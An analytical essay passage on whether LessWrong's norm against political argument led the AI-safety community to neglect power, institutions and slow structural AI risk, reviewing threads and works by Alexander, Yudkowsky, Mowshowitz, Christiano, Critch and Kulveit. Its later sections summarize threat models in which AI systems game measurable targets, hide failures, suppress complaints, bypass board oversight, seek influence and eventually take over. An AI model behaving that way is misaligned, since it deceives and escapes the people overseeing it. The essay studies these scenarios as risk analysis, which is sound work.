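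Christiano had said this link was missing, and he remained unconvinced. He found it very plausible that fear of manipulation makes people worse at power struggles, but thought it was a stretch to say it makes them worse at studying conflict. Critch had no data on the question. He said only that the mechanism was probably at work in "a bunch of people," and that he was more confident that the weakness existed than in any explanation of it. His lower confidence in the explanations weakens his case against the 2007 essay in particular.

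The fuller version of his theory would be difficult to test. He suggested that fear of manipulation also leads people to value careful reasoning, which makes them better at thinking about power, and that this explains why the community outperforms mainstream AI researchers. If the same fear can make some people better at the subject and others worse, almost any level of skill would fit the theory unless one can say in advance who will react in which way. As a modest remedy, he wanted people to become less easily alarmed by possible manipulation and to make room for writing about power among many groups and AI systems, while keeping their commitment to careful reasoning.

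### Other explanations in the thread

Several commenters gave reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with disliking politics. One was enthusiastic about research on cooperation and bargaining, but thought it wasn't obvious whether it would do more good than technical alignment. This commenter, who might represent part of the resistance Critch had met, said that the disagreement was about particular arguments and that a general aversion to political thinking couldn't easily explain it. Another thought people had to solve the problem of competition among AI users, but worked on alignment because he had "nothing intelligent to say" about competition. A third knew that power was important but had chosen to specialize and leave it to groups such as the governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

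These statements deserve about as much weight as Critch's recollections of private conversations, because they are specific and come from the kind of people he was describing. But people can be wrong about their own motives, and someone with an aversion to politics might sincerely describe it as a division of labor. The commenter who professed to have nothing intelligent to say might also have had more to say on a forum that regularly discussed politics.

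Some commenters also gave politics less weight because of what they expected from AI. One argued that a fully developed artificial general intelligence would make the ranking of countries unimportant, as the discovery of aliens might. Another thought that politics could moderate the risks, but that the outcome would depend on whether the first project to build a superhuman AI had made it safe.

A commenter connected Critch's complaint with a distinction from Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Conflict Vs. Mistake*. Mistake theorists treat political disagreements as errors that people can correct by reasoning together, while conflict theorists treat them as struggles between groups with opposed interests. The commenter thought that rationalists lean strongly toward mistake theory, partly as an emotional defense against the possibility that some people can't be reasoned with. This would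 tend to make them underestimate power, since a real power struggle may continue however well everyone communicates. Someone questioned this in a reply, noting that one of the community's best-known stories, in which an AI turns the world into paperclips, is about an enormous imbalance of power.

The thread also contains a small example of the reaction Critch had described. A commenter who thought his argument was decent warned that the phrase "power dynamics" would lead many readers to dismiss it without reading it, and that they would be right to. The commenter considered "power" too vague to explain how anything works and suggested "bargaining dynamics" instead. Another commenter answered that power is complicated because it partly depends on what people believe about it. An official may obey a minister only because she expects everyone else to obey him, and if a rumor changes that expectation,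 he can lose his power overnight. This commenter thought existing formal tools were far from able to describe most such situations. In a further reply, a commenter disagreed and recommended the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining.

Only one commenter reported searching LessWrong for a neglected subject, in this case confidence-building measures. These are steps that rival states take to reassure each other, such as the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea. The search found five mentions. The commenter had written two, two more were incidental, and the last was a newsletter's summary of a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre on military uses of AI. This is a striking gap for a forum concerned with an AI race, though a search for "arms control" or "treaty" might have found more. The result supports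 Critch's claim that LessWrong neglected some questions about states, but it can't show whether the norm, the simple-case-first habit or a lack of expertise was responsible.

Another reader complained that the discussion was too abstract and asked what the community had lost by trusting the 2007 essay too much. Critch doesn't answer this in his post. He names no analysis of power that users voted down, no moderator who removed one, and no researcher who abandoned a project because of the norm. His post was political in the broad sense and criticized the forum's habits, yet it appeared on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It has 189 points, and only a few other posts that link to the 2007 essay have more.

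## What LessWrong published on institutions and government

Critch named no analysis of power that LessWrong had rejected. Another way to test the claim is to look at what people on and around the site wrote about institutions and how others received it. The best-known examples are an essay by Scott Alexander, a book by Yudkowsky and a series by Zvi Mowshowitz. All three are about why companies, professions and governments keep doing things that hardly anyone wants.

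### Alexander on competition

Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) on his own blog, Slate Star Codex, nine days after Bensinger proposed "hard mode." LessWrong later carried a copy with its own comments. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for whatever makes civilization cruel. Alexander uses the name for "multipolar traps," in which competition leaves everyone worse off and nobody can escape by acting alone.

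One of his fourteen examples is a lake that fish farmers pollute. To use invented figures, suppose ten farms share the lake, and each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $100 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. An owner who installs one alone spends $300 to save $100. If all ten install filters, each spends $300 and saves $1,000. Every owner would gain from a rule that made everyone install a filter, but none has a reason to install one alone.

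Several of Alexander's examples are about government. He puts American spending on corporate welfare at around $100 billion a year, and says it survives because any official who attacks it may lose donations to a rival who doesn't. Only 9 percent of Americans liked Congress at the time, but 62 percent of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person. He concludes that representatives win reelection by serving their districts at the country's expense. He also thinks prison terms keep growing because one released prisoner who kills someone can end a politician's career. He doesn't blame a party for any of this, because he thinks anyone who held these jobs would face the same incentives.

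Alexander lists four things that have kept such traps from destroying everything people value. Resources are sometimes plentiful. Bodies have physical limits, so even a slave owner has to let people sleep. Companies and politicians have to satisfy customers and voters to some extent. And people can coordinate, through governments, professions or by shunning cheats. He expects technology to weaken all four, and hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and can end the competition permanently.

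Alexander thinks seriously about institutions, but he says little about how they work. He writes that "government can easily solve the pollution problem with fish farms." A real agency would need boats, chemists and inspectors to catch owners who switch their filters off at night. The essay mostly takes this state capacity for granted. Alexander explains why legislators want to keep a subsidy, but not how a bill passes, who can block it or why some subsidies do end. He says people can redesign incentives only when they have an incentive to do so, which makes successful reforms hard to explain.

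Some LessWrong commenters tried to fill these gaps. Alexander had considered the argument that an absolute monarch faces no competition, though he worried that the monarch might be another Stalin. Several people replied that a dictator depends on generals and officials and must constantly compete to keep them loyal. Two recommended *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book by two political scientists. Another commenter described how scientists could raise their standards without all switching at once. Each could praise colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average and criticize those whose methods are laxer, until strictness became an advantage. On another blog, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argued that Alexander's essay was too pessimistic because it seemed to assume that people are 100 percent selfish. Even 95 percent selfishness, it argued, would leave room for niceness to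 win.

A later LessWrong post, *Moloch*, shows how the norm affected this kind of work. Its writer, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended Alexander's idea to election campaigns but said he had no interest in discussing current political examples. He could still analyze what campaigns reward, but readers who disagreed could not test his account against a recent campaign without raising the kind of example he didn't want to discuss.

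Another LessWrong post, *Are there non-AI projects focused on defeating Moloch*, asked why there seemed to be projects against particular coordination problems but none against the general one, apart from building a superintelligence. The question suggests a reason for neglecting reform that doesn't involve the 2007 essay, since a person who expects a well-designed AI to solve every coordination problem at once will see little point in spending ten years improving a civil service.

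### *Inadequate Equilibria*

In 2017, ten years after he warned writers about political examples, Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book on failing institutions that is also on LessWrong as a series of nine chapters. It starts from the theory of efficient markets. If a share were obviously underpriced, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price, so an amateur should not expect to find bargains. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to other goals that many people share, such as curing a disease. He asks whether somebody who found a better way would gain by adopting it. If not, the better way may go unused for decades, and an amateur may be right to think the experts have missed something.

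He sorts the causes of failure into three kinds. In the first, decision-makers gain little from deciding well. American tax law, for example, makes it cheaper for employers than for patients to pay for medical care, so the buyer is not the patient. In the second, decision-makers can't reliably learn what they need to know, even if someone else knows it. The third is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, although everybody would do better if they all changed together. The polluted lake is an example of this third kind.

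Much of this theory comes in a dialogue between a puzzled visitor and Cecie, who explains how the visitor's hosts got stuck. The visitor suggests that politicians and voters may be the key issue, but Cecie prefers to begin with venture capital, which she considers a simpler version of the same problem. An investor may turn down a start-up she likes because she expects later investors to turn it down. Similarly, 60 percent of voters might prefer an independent candidate to both front-runners but not vote for her, because each expects the others to vote for a front-runner.

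Yudkowsky wrote about elections to explain something rather than to score a point, but he is mainly concerned with when an individual can know or do better than the status quo. Several later chapters are about how far to trust one's own judgment against experts'. A patient can use this advice immediately, but someone who wants to change the tax rule on medical care also has to know which committee handles it, whether the tax office could administer a replacement and which industries would fight the change. The book's theory helps with the last question but hardly at all with the others. Yudkowsky also warns readers against finding inadequacy wherever they look, which he compares to being blind.

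Critch said the book had pushed the community toward thinking about power. That seems fair, since it gave thousands of programmers terms for describing how institutions fail. But a reader could finish it believing that institutions are badly broken and that the sensible response is to work around them.

### Moral mazes

*Immoral Mazes* is a series of seventeen posts that Zvi Mowshowitz published on LessWrong between December 2019 and February 2020. The name comes from *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. Mowshowitz begins by disagreeing with Alexander. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he says that people who despair over competition imagine it as nearly perfect, so that anyone who refuses to make some terrible sacrifice for an advantage will lose to someone who makes it. He argues that real competition usually leaves slack. He points out that kingdoms do not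 reliably expand until they break, and that most people are better off than they have ever been.

He then describes how this slack disappears inside large organizations. In a pump company with six levels of management, for example, the supervisor at the bottom can see whether the pumps work. A manager three levels up sees only reports from other managers, and her boss judges her by similar reports and by how well she gets on with colleagues. If she spends an hour a day improving the pumps and her rival spends it looking loyal and successful, the rival is more likely to be promoted. After enough promotions, most of the senior people are good at looking successful, and they choose others like themselves. In this theory of institutional decay, the company gradually loses its ability to make good pumps without anyone deciding that it should.

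One reader complained that the series started with Moloch's puzzle and ended with something different, since insufficient information and office politics can ruin an organization that has no competitors. The complaint is reasonable, but it also shows why Mowshowitz's theory matters for government. No rival can drive a ministry out of business, so his theory explains a ministry's internal decline better than Alexander's does.

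Mowshowitz says more about remedies than Alexander or Yudkowsky do. He advises employees, founders and donors on how to recognize a maze and escape from one, and in separate posts he proposes ways to fight mazes, protect large projects from them and build a complete alternative to them. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* compares his series with *The Dictator's Handbook*, which treats government as a game between rulers and the ruled and assumes that rulers mostly want to stay in power. The post finds some similarities between the two but says they lead to very different ideas about improvement. A reformer following Mowshowitz might remove layers of management, while one following the *Handbook* would try to increase the number of people a ruler has to please, which is a matter of elections and constitutions.

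The three works can help a reader anticipate problems with a law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents. Alexander's would lead the reader to expect companies to hide incidents if their competitors do. Yudkowsky's would lead the reader to ask whether the officials who receive a report could understand it and would gain anything by acting on it. Mowshowitz's theory suggests that an alarming report would become milder as it passed up through the company. These predictions are useful, and political scientists would recognize them. But none of the three works explains how to get the law through a legislature, probably with votes from a party that dislikes regulation, or how to find money and staff for the office that receives the reports.

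LessWrong readers welcomed this kind of writing. Mowshowitz's seventeen posts have between 48 and 182 points each, and more than 300 comments in total. The most popular post on the *Moral Mazes* tag page is "Recursive Middle Manager Hell" from January 2023, with 224 points. It was written by Raemon, the moderator who wanted to keep a special front-page rule for political posts. He evidently saw no conflict between that rule and writing about how institutions go bad. Mowshowitz's series, *Immoral Mazes*, also appears on the Alignment Forum, where its posts have 8 to 34 points and no comments. Alignment researchers may have ignored it, but LessWrong was its main home, so people may have replied there instead.

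### Ten posts about politics

Posts about actual governments and current disputes are a harder test of the norm than abstract theories of failure. The ten posts below all appear in the list of links under *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, and their points are as of July 2026.

| Date | Post | Subject | Party, politician or camp in the title | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017 | Book Review: The Captured Economy | How interest groups profit from regulation | None | 14 |
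| Apr 2021 | A Modest Proposal for Republicans | Link to an essay of advice for the party | Republicans | 9 |
| Feb 2022 | Russia has Invaded Ukraine | The invasion, on the day it began | None | 174 |
| Jun 2022 | Is there any way someone could post about public policy relating to abortion access... | Whether such a post could avoid heavy downvoting | None | 18 |
| Jun 2023 | The Dictatorship Problem | The danger of dictatorship | None | 36 |
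| Sep 2023 | Careless talk on US-China AI competition? | How people in AI safety describe the rivalry | None | 18 |
| Sep 2024 | Any Trump Supporters Want to Dialogue? | An invitation to a conversation | Donald Trump | 15 |
| Nov 2024 | Making a conservative case for alignment | How to interest conservatives in AI safety | Conservatives | 208 |
| Dec 2025 | A high integrity/epistemics political coalition? | Organizing in politics without lowering standards of honesty | None | 149 |
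| Jan 2026 | What Washington Says About AGI | US politicians' views on advanced AI | None | 135 |

LessWrong users gave 174 points to a post about a war and 135 to one about opinion in Washington, so they did not reject politics as a subject. The scores fit a dislike of partisan argument a little better, since the posts that name Republicans and Trump have two of the three lowest. But neither is good evidence of hostility. One post is a link to an essay on another site, which many readers may already have seen, and the other is a request for a conversation that doesn't argue for anything. The post with the highest score names a political camp in its title, though it was written to win that camp's support for AI safety rather than to praise or attack it.

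The review of *The Captured Economy* has only 14 points, even though it discusses the kind of political economy that critics say LessWrong lacked. Its title doesn't name a party, so dislike of partisanship can't easily explain the low score. However, the site was only just recovering from years of decline, and fewer people were voting.

These ten posts can't establish a pattern, because a different selection from the same list could make politics look more or less welcome. Titles are also a crude guide, since a writer may name politicians only in the text. Karma rose as the site grew, so 14 points in 2017 meant a warmer reception than 14 points in 2024. The list doesn't record which posts the moderators put on the front page, and a post that stayed on a personal blog would have had fewer readers to vote for it. Every post on the list links to the 2007 essay, so the writers probably knew they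 were close to what the norm discourages. Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI," a widely read argument from 2022, isn't on the list.

The same post can score very differently with different audiences. Two of these posts also appeared on the EA Forum. The conservative case for alignment has 208 points on LessWrong and 44 on the EA Forum, while the post on US-China competition has 18 on LessWrong and 52 on the EA Forum. Someone who saw only the scores for the US-China post might conclude that LessWrong was unusually hostile to international politics, while someone who saw only the scores for the conservative case might conclude that it was unusually receptive to domestic politics.

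Twenty LessWrong posts on the list have at least 100 points, and counting all of them leaves less room for selective choice. Ten date from before 2022, and none of those is mainly about a particular government, war or political camp. The closest are Critch's post on power and the reprint that advises against political examples, which both discuss the community's own habits. Of the ten from 2022 or later, four are about such things: the posts on Ukraine, conservatives, a coalition and Washington. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that LessWrong users first discussed politics at the meta level and moved toward the object level once events forced them to. The count can't show whether the norm had held them back, because before 2022 people who worried about AI also had much less government activity to write about.

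Posts can also meet resistance in the comments. Two commenters linked to the 2007 essay under "Power Buys You Distance From The Crime," a 2019 post by a user called Elizabeth about how powerful people cause harm indirectly. One of those comments has 72 points. Such links are what we would expect if LessWrong excluded politics, but a commenter may equally link to the essay while defending the post, and the score doesn't show whether readers were supporting an objection or a defense. The abortion question is a clearer case, because the person who wrote it expected heavy downvoting for a post on a public policy and asked in advance how to avoid it.

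### The 2025 question about AI governance

In 2025 two users, Severin T. Seehrich and Benjamin Schmidt, wrote in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* that they were surprised LessWrong "still barely addresses governance and outreach." They pointed out that even MIRI had moved from technical research to informing policymakers and the public. They also argued that solving alignment would not be enough, because people might still gradually lose control as institutions came to rely on AI.

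Their third reason was that ControlAI, a campaign group, had sent unsolicited emails to members of the British Parliament, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Seehrich and Schmidt considered this proof that pessimists about politics were badly calibrated. It does show that strangers can get meetings with politicians. But the 33 percent success rate counts only politicians who had agreed to meet, and signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting for a law that one's party opposes.

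A moderator disputed the premise, guessing that about 15 percent of submissions to LessWrong concerned AI governance or outreach, which would make it one of the site's most popular subjects. He then reviewed a sample of posts with the AI tag and classed 34 percent as clearly relevant to governance and another 12 percent as possibly relevant. One of the thread's authors reviewed the same titles and counted only 12 to 15 percent, or 9 to 13 percent without their own post.

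The two counts differ mainly in what they include. The moderator counted any post that bore on AI policy, such as Mowshowitz's regular AI news roundups, which nearly always cover some. The author judged by titles and looked for posts about governance itself. The author's percentages come from four posts and a possible fifth, so the sample must have contained only about thirty. With a sample that small, either percentage could easily be ten points too high or too low. Still, even the lower count is hard to reconcile with a ban on the subject. It also doesn't measure quality, since a site's writers could publish a good deal on AI policy and know little about how a legislature works.

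Only a few answers in the thread blamed the norm. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wants a treaty against developing superintelligence, thought most of the reasons were historical. He said politics had been the mind-killer on LessWrong, and might still be, but the European Union's AI Act and a California bill that nearly became law showed progress was possible. He gave more weight to career obstacles, saying that few technical people were willing to retrain and that advanced courses in AI governance had few places.

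Another user saw a deeper conflict between LessWrong and politics, because the site expects people to say what is true even when doing so is socially harmful, while effective politics requires some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient evidence. This user advised anyone doing political outreach to read LessWrong but never comment under their real name. Someone replied that deception often backfires, and that ControlAI had done well by being completely frank. MIRI similarly says of its own work that watered-down messages won't win support for measures as drastic as the ones it wants. The first user later conceded that people in the community had been practicing political tact for years. For example, they said, campaigners talked about stopping AI, which most people understand, and avoided the harder question of whose values a finished AI would serve.

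If that user is right about real names, the norm against political argument is only part of the obstacle. A lobbyist's candid post about which senator might change his vote would be valuable to LessWrong readers, but the senator's staff could read it too, so the lobbyist has a good reason not to publish it even if every moderator would welcome it.

Several people thought the missing writers were elsewhere. Those who wanted to do outreach had joined groups such as PauseAI, and many who wrote about AI policy published on Substack without cross-posting to LessWrong. One author accepted a friend's explanation that many of the most competent people had already moved into governance and had little to gain from impressing other LessWrong users. Another commenter noted that two of the most successful pieces of outreach, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, were separate websites, and doubted that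 either would have done better as a LessWrong post. The commenter added that the organization behind LessWrong had helped publish *AI 2027*, and that Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz, all among the site's ten highest-scoring users, did a great deal of outreach.

This explanation for the shortage doesn't require any hostility to politics, but the norm could still have contributed. Someone who found LessWrong unwelcoming in 2012 might have built an audience on another site and had no reason to return. One commenter, who favored a separate forum for AI policy, said that policy specialists would be reluctant to comment on LessWrong because its manner didn't suit them and hostile outsiders could use their comments against them. Someone else worried that a separate forum would leave non-technical people to write policy with nobody to correct them.

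People already disagreed about what kind of political work was missing. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series on LessWrong, estimated that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate. It argued that this ratio was backwards, that most governance research was too abstract to help anyone pass a law, and that good policy ideas need advocates to get them enacted. The writer was also raising money for an advocacy organization, and so had an interest in the conclusion, but one could make a similar complaint about the three works on institutions.

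Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, described the harm this separation does, as seen from the government side. She had recently attended a meeting at a European institution that was drafting the code of practice for the AI Act, and asked the panel about encouraging mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes an answer. Most of the experts had never heard of mechanistic interpretability. She also told LessWrong readers that the Act's discussion of systemic risks mentions AI systems' "alignment with human intent". She considered this a great victory for their field and thought most of them had missed it.

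## Slow structural AI failure on the alignment forums, 2019 to 2025

By 2017 Alexander and Yudkowsky had explained how institutions get stuck, but in the usual story about AI, a single machine still outwitted its makers and seized power. Three later texts describe a slower failure, in which people lose control through markets and governments. Paul Christiano published the first in 2019, twelve years after "Politics is the Mind-Killer." Andrew Critch published the second in 2021, and Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published the third in 2025. If the norm caused part of the delay before Christiano's text, we would expect some readers to have complained that these texts were political or replied with links to the 2007 essay. The authors might also have mentioned the norm when they explained why the subject had attracted so little work.

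### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he *should*. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't be used to help Bob decide, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning mostly works by trying many things and doing more of what scores well, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between the goals organizations can measure and the goals people care about.

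One of Christiano's examples is policing. A city wants less crime but can only count reported crimes and complaints, so it rewards an AI system for lowering the count. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets. Later it finds easier ways to lower the count. Donald Hobson, a reader, imagined a system that makes the crime report form longer so that people report fewer crimes. He thought people would quickly notice such tricks and stop them. Christiano agrees that corrections will work for a while. But people can only forbid the tricks they recognize, and as the system becomes more complicated, they need other AI systems to find the rest. Those systems also learn from whatever their owners can measure. In his scenario, the police eventually maintain a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

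Christiano expects companies to follow the same pattern, profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Legislation will seem to solve problems while making the real ones harder to see. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while and the early stages will resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The rest of the post is about AI systems that seek influence, behave well as long as doing so benefits them, and might all stop obeying during a crisis such as a war.

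Christiano's post is about political economy and discusses regulators, legislators and rival states. LessWrong readers gave it 437 points, compared with 308 for the 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". Habryka added Christiano's post to the site's curated posts, a small selection that moderators recommend, and expected people to use it as a reference for quite a while. None of the 55 comments on the post calls it political or cites the norm against political argument.

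Wei Dai wrote the most popular comment, which had 105 points. He worried that one vivid story would convince readers that it described the main danger, and he listed five others. In one of them, some countries let a single AI run their whole economy because that gives them an advantage over countries that forbid it. Part of his complaint was that Christiano had left out some ways competition between states could end badly.

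Carl Shulman, another longtime writer on AI risk, objected that Christiano's wording hid the violence in his scenario. A journalist at Vox had read the post as a prediction that people would become irrelevant, whereas Shulman thought the AI systems it described would end up controlling the armies. Christiano conceded that the part about measurable goals was misleading in one respect, because he thought the period in which people gradually lose control might last only about a year before an outright robot takeover. He had focused on that period because it was the last chance to prevent the disaster.

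Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann argued that organizations already chase what they can measure and companies already seek influence, but people usually keep both in check to some degree. He asked why AI should make these problems worse. Christiano answered that current machine learning methods are especially good at pursuing measurable goals, though he didn't think this was necessarily true of AI.

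Richard Ngo doubted that AI systems would all turn on people at once. He compared it to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which would be disastrous but is unlikely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power. So readers were willing to discuss coups, and Dai's example came from the distant past, as Yudkowsky had advised. When Ngo later reread the post to quote its examples, he found them so vague that he became less confident in the scenario.

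Christiano came closest to avoiding political argument in the thread when he said he preferred the word "influence" to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is. A reader of Critch's post on power made much the same suggestion two years later. Both gave precision as a reason, but Christiano's wish to avoid a debate about power also suggests that he didn't expect readers to enjoy one.

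### Critch's production web

In March 2021, two months before he argued that the community had a blind spot about power, Critch told several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI is responsible. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) compares the danger to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone. Critch thinks some economic processes work this way, so correcting or shutting down one AI system would make little difference.

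In his main story, several companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. Soon the most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade mainly with each other. They make deals too quickly to wait for banks, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can win an antitrust case, which requires showing harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that these companies are not working toward human survival, people depend on the companies for everything and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

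Critch then changes the details to show that the ending doesn't depend on them. Software may replace engineers before managers, or banks may automate and keep up. In one version, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom, so the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch's argument about why states might lose the capacity to regulate is much more specific than anything in *Meditations on Moloch*.

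LessWrong's moderators curated this post too. By May 2024 it had 271 points and 64 comments, according to a list of Critch's posts. One reviewer made every student they mentored in alignment study it, and thought people with a rationalist outlook could easily miss its main point, that a disaster doesn't require any agent to take over the world. Another reader replied that the biggest problems do involve such agents, and that the post was a distraction from them.

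Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano raised a more technical objection, asking why companies' owners would end up ruined if each company's AI really served them. Critch answered with the example of a company whose AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. Rival companies skip these meetings and move faster, so the board tells its own AI to skip them too. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is simply misaligned, and that alignment research is meant to prevent this.

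Christiano also doubted that ruthless companies would win quickly. Suppose one person reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the person's fortune grows about 6,900-fold and their share falls by closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. On these figures, competition alone would take a very long time to squeeze out people who care about something besides growth.

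Shulman objected that the United States and China regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Their economies were more than $20 trillion and more than $14 trillion respectively, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn them, and that there were few enough major powers to make a bargain feasible. Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent at most. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

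Critch's post mentions only an imaginary Country A and Country B, but Shulman named actual states and estimated their strength. None of these critics cited the 2007 essay or objected that the subject was political. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped Critch develop the idea, went further and brought up monopolies, unions and regulatory capture. He thought the danger might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. His LessWrong account has only 3 karma, so he evidently took little other part in the site. He had written a white paper on the political economy of reinforcement learning, and LessWrong could have benefited from more contributions from him.

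In this post, Critch explains the neglect of his subject without mentioning politics. He says there is little overlap between the researchers who think technically about threats to humanity and those who think technically about group processes. He adds that scholars in the humanities and social sciences had been discovering most of these risks, while few people were studying how to build AI systems that avoid them. In the comments, he cites Christiano's skepticism about Critch's favored research as a major reason to expect three to five more years of neglect. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper a little under four years later.

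### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People have some explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but a government also has to keep its population reasonably content because it needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and his coauthors expect machines to become more competitive than people at almost everything society needs, including labor, decision making, art and even companionship. People would then lose the influence that comes from being needed, even if no AI sought power or betrayed anyone.

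Suppose a government raises 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce joins a general strike, the government loses about a third of its revenue within weeks, so it has good reason to negotiate. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and 70 percent of the revenue comes from a few companies that own data centers. The same strike would barely reduce the government's revenue. Citizens could still vote, but they could no longer use a strike to threaten that revenue if the government ignored them between elections or stopped holding elections.

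The economy and culture would change in similar ways. A bakery has to make bread that people like because people buy it with the wages they earn. If most buyers and sellers are automated companies, serving people becomes a minor line of business. Stories and political ideas have also had to appeal to people to spread, since people wrote them and passed them on. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat them instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these losses would reinforce each other. People with less money and less say over what they read and hear would find it harder to win protection from the state.

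Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI obey its designers would not be enough, and that humans could still go extinct. This is close to the position that Christiano and Shulman had disputed in 2021. Shulman relied on governments to stop a disaster, and the new paper makes the position more plausible by giving a reason why governments might become less willing to do so. But Shulman's reply still has some force, because a state's leaders would also die in a human extinction, and honest AI advisers would presumably tell them so.

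*Position*, a version by the same six authors, appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The copy that Kulveit posted on the EA Forum received only 45 points and four comments. In one of them, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that most people don't regret it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an aristocrat who lost his privileges could still vote, sell his labor and refuse to fight, and the paper is about what happens when those things stop mattering. Barnett's question was political in the broad sense, since it concerned whose loss of power is acceptable, but he put it as a matter of ethics.

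The paper led to further discussion on LessWrong. "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2 February 2025) has 151 points, "Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment" (August 2025) has 64, and "Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy" (March 2026) has 161. All three link to Christiano's 2019 post, so LessWrong writers were by then treating slow failure as a continuing subject.

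### Why the detailed accounts came late

The ideas were older than 2019. Christiano says that none of his concerns are new. Critch lists several predecessors, including a 2016 paper on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety, Alexander's 2016 idea of an "ascended economy" that runs without people, and work by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe on structural risk. LessWrong lacked a detailed story that people could cite and argue with. One reader complained that Christiano linked to no earlier work, which made it hard to tell whether he was summarizing published texts or things his circle already knew. If his friends had been saying these things for years without publishing them, the reason could be the deliberate silence about who would control AI, or equally that they were too busy to write them down.

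The best-documented reason for the delay is that many people expected a sudden takeover, which gave them little cause to study slow changes in institutions. People with that expectation would be likely to ask when the fast part of a slow story begins, and several readers did. Shulman thought a half-controlled world would be unstable and soon tip one way or the other. Hobson said that a superintelligence could arrive at any time and make the slow process irrelevant. Zack Davis wrote that students of Yudkowsky had long imagined one AI improving itself in a world much like the present, and he valued Christiano's post for showing what could go wrong if AI changed society first. Christiano expected something closer to the old story if progress was fast enough. His post and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues both introduce their subject by contrasting it with an abrupt takeover.

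People may also have avoided the subject because they couldn't see what to do about it. Under Christiano's post, Mowshowitz asked what anyone should do if the collapse was already happening, and the only reply suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm. Critch anticipated this reaction in 2021 and asked readers not to reject a problem merely because he hadn't offered a solution. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If this explanation is right, people will agree the problem is serious and then work on something else. A 2026 LessWrong post on extreme power concentration describes nearly the same pattern, in which most people seem to agree that it's a large concern but many aren't sure what to do.

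A preference for mathematical problems does not seem to have been the main obstacle to work on structural risk, since Shulman and Christiano had reservations even when Critch presented the subject in technical form. Critch, who had complained that the subject was neglected, recommended research on how several AI systems learn to interact, and on social choice, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Shulman doubted that the first would help much and thought the important coordination problems were between people, while they were still developing AI. Christiano, the alignment researcher Critch was trying to persuade, thought that improving coordination among existing people and institutions, and studying their problems in detail, was generally more valuable than Critch's technical proposals, though he did not take up that study himself.

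The Alignment Forum's restriction to alignment research probably had some effect. When Wei Dai listed other dangers in 2019, such as AI-driven persuasion that leaves people effectively insane, Christiano classed several of them as separate problems from alignment. His own post, which has 106 points on the forum, fitted there because he presented it as an account of what happens if alignment fails. Critch said he wouldn't call the fields he recommended alignment research. Someone writing about the civil service would have had to connect it to alignment or publish elsewhere, even if Yudkowsky had never written about politics.

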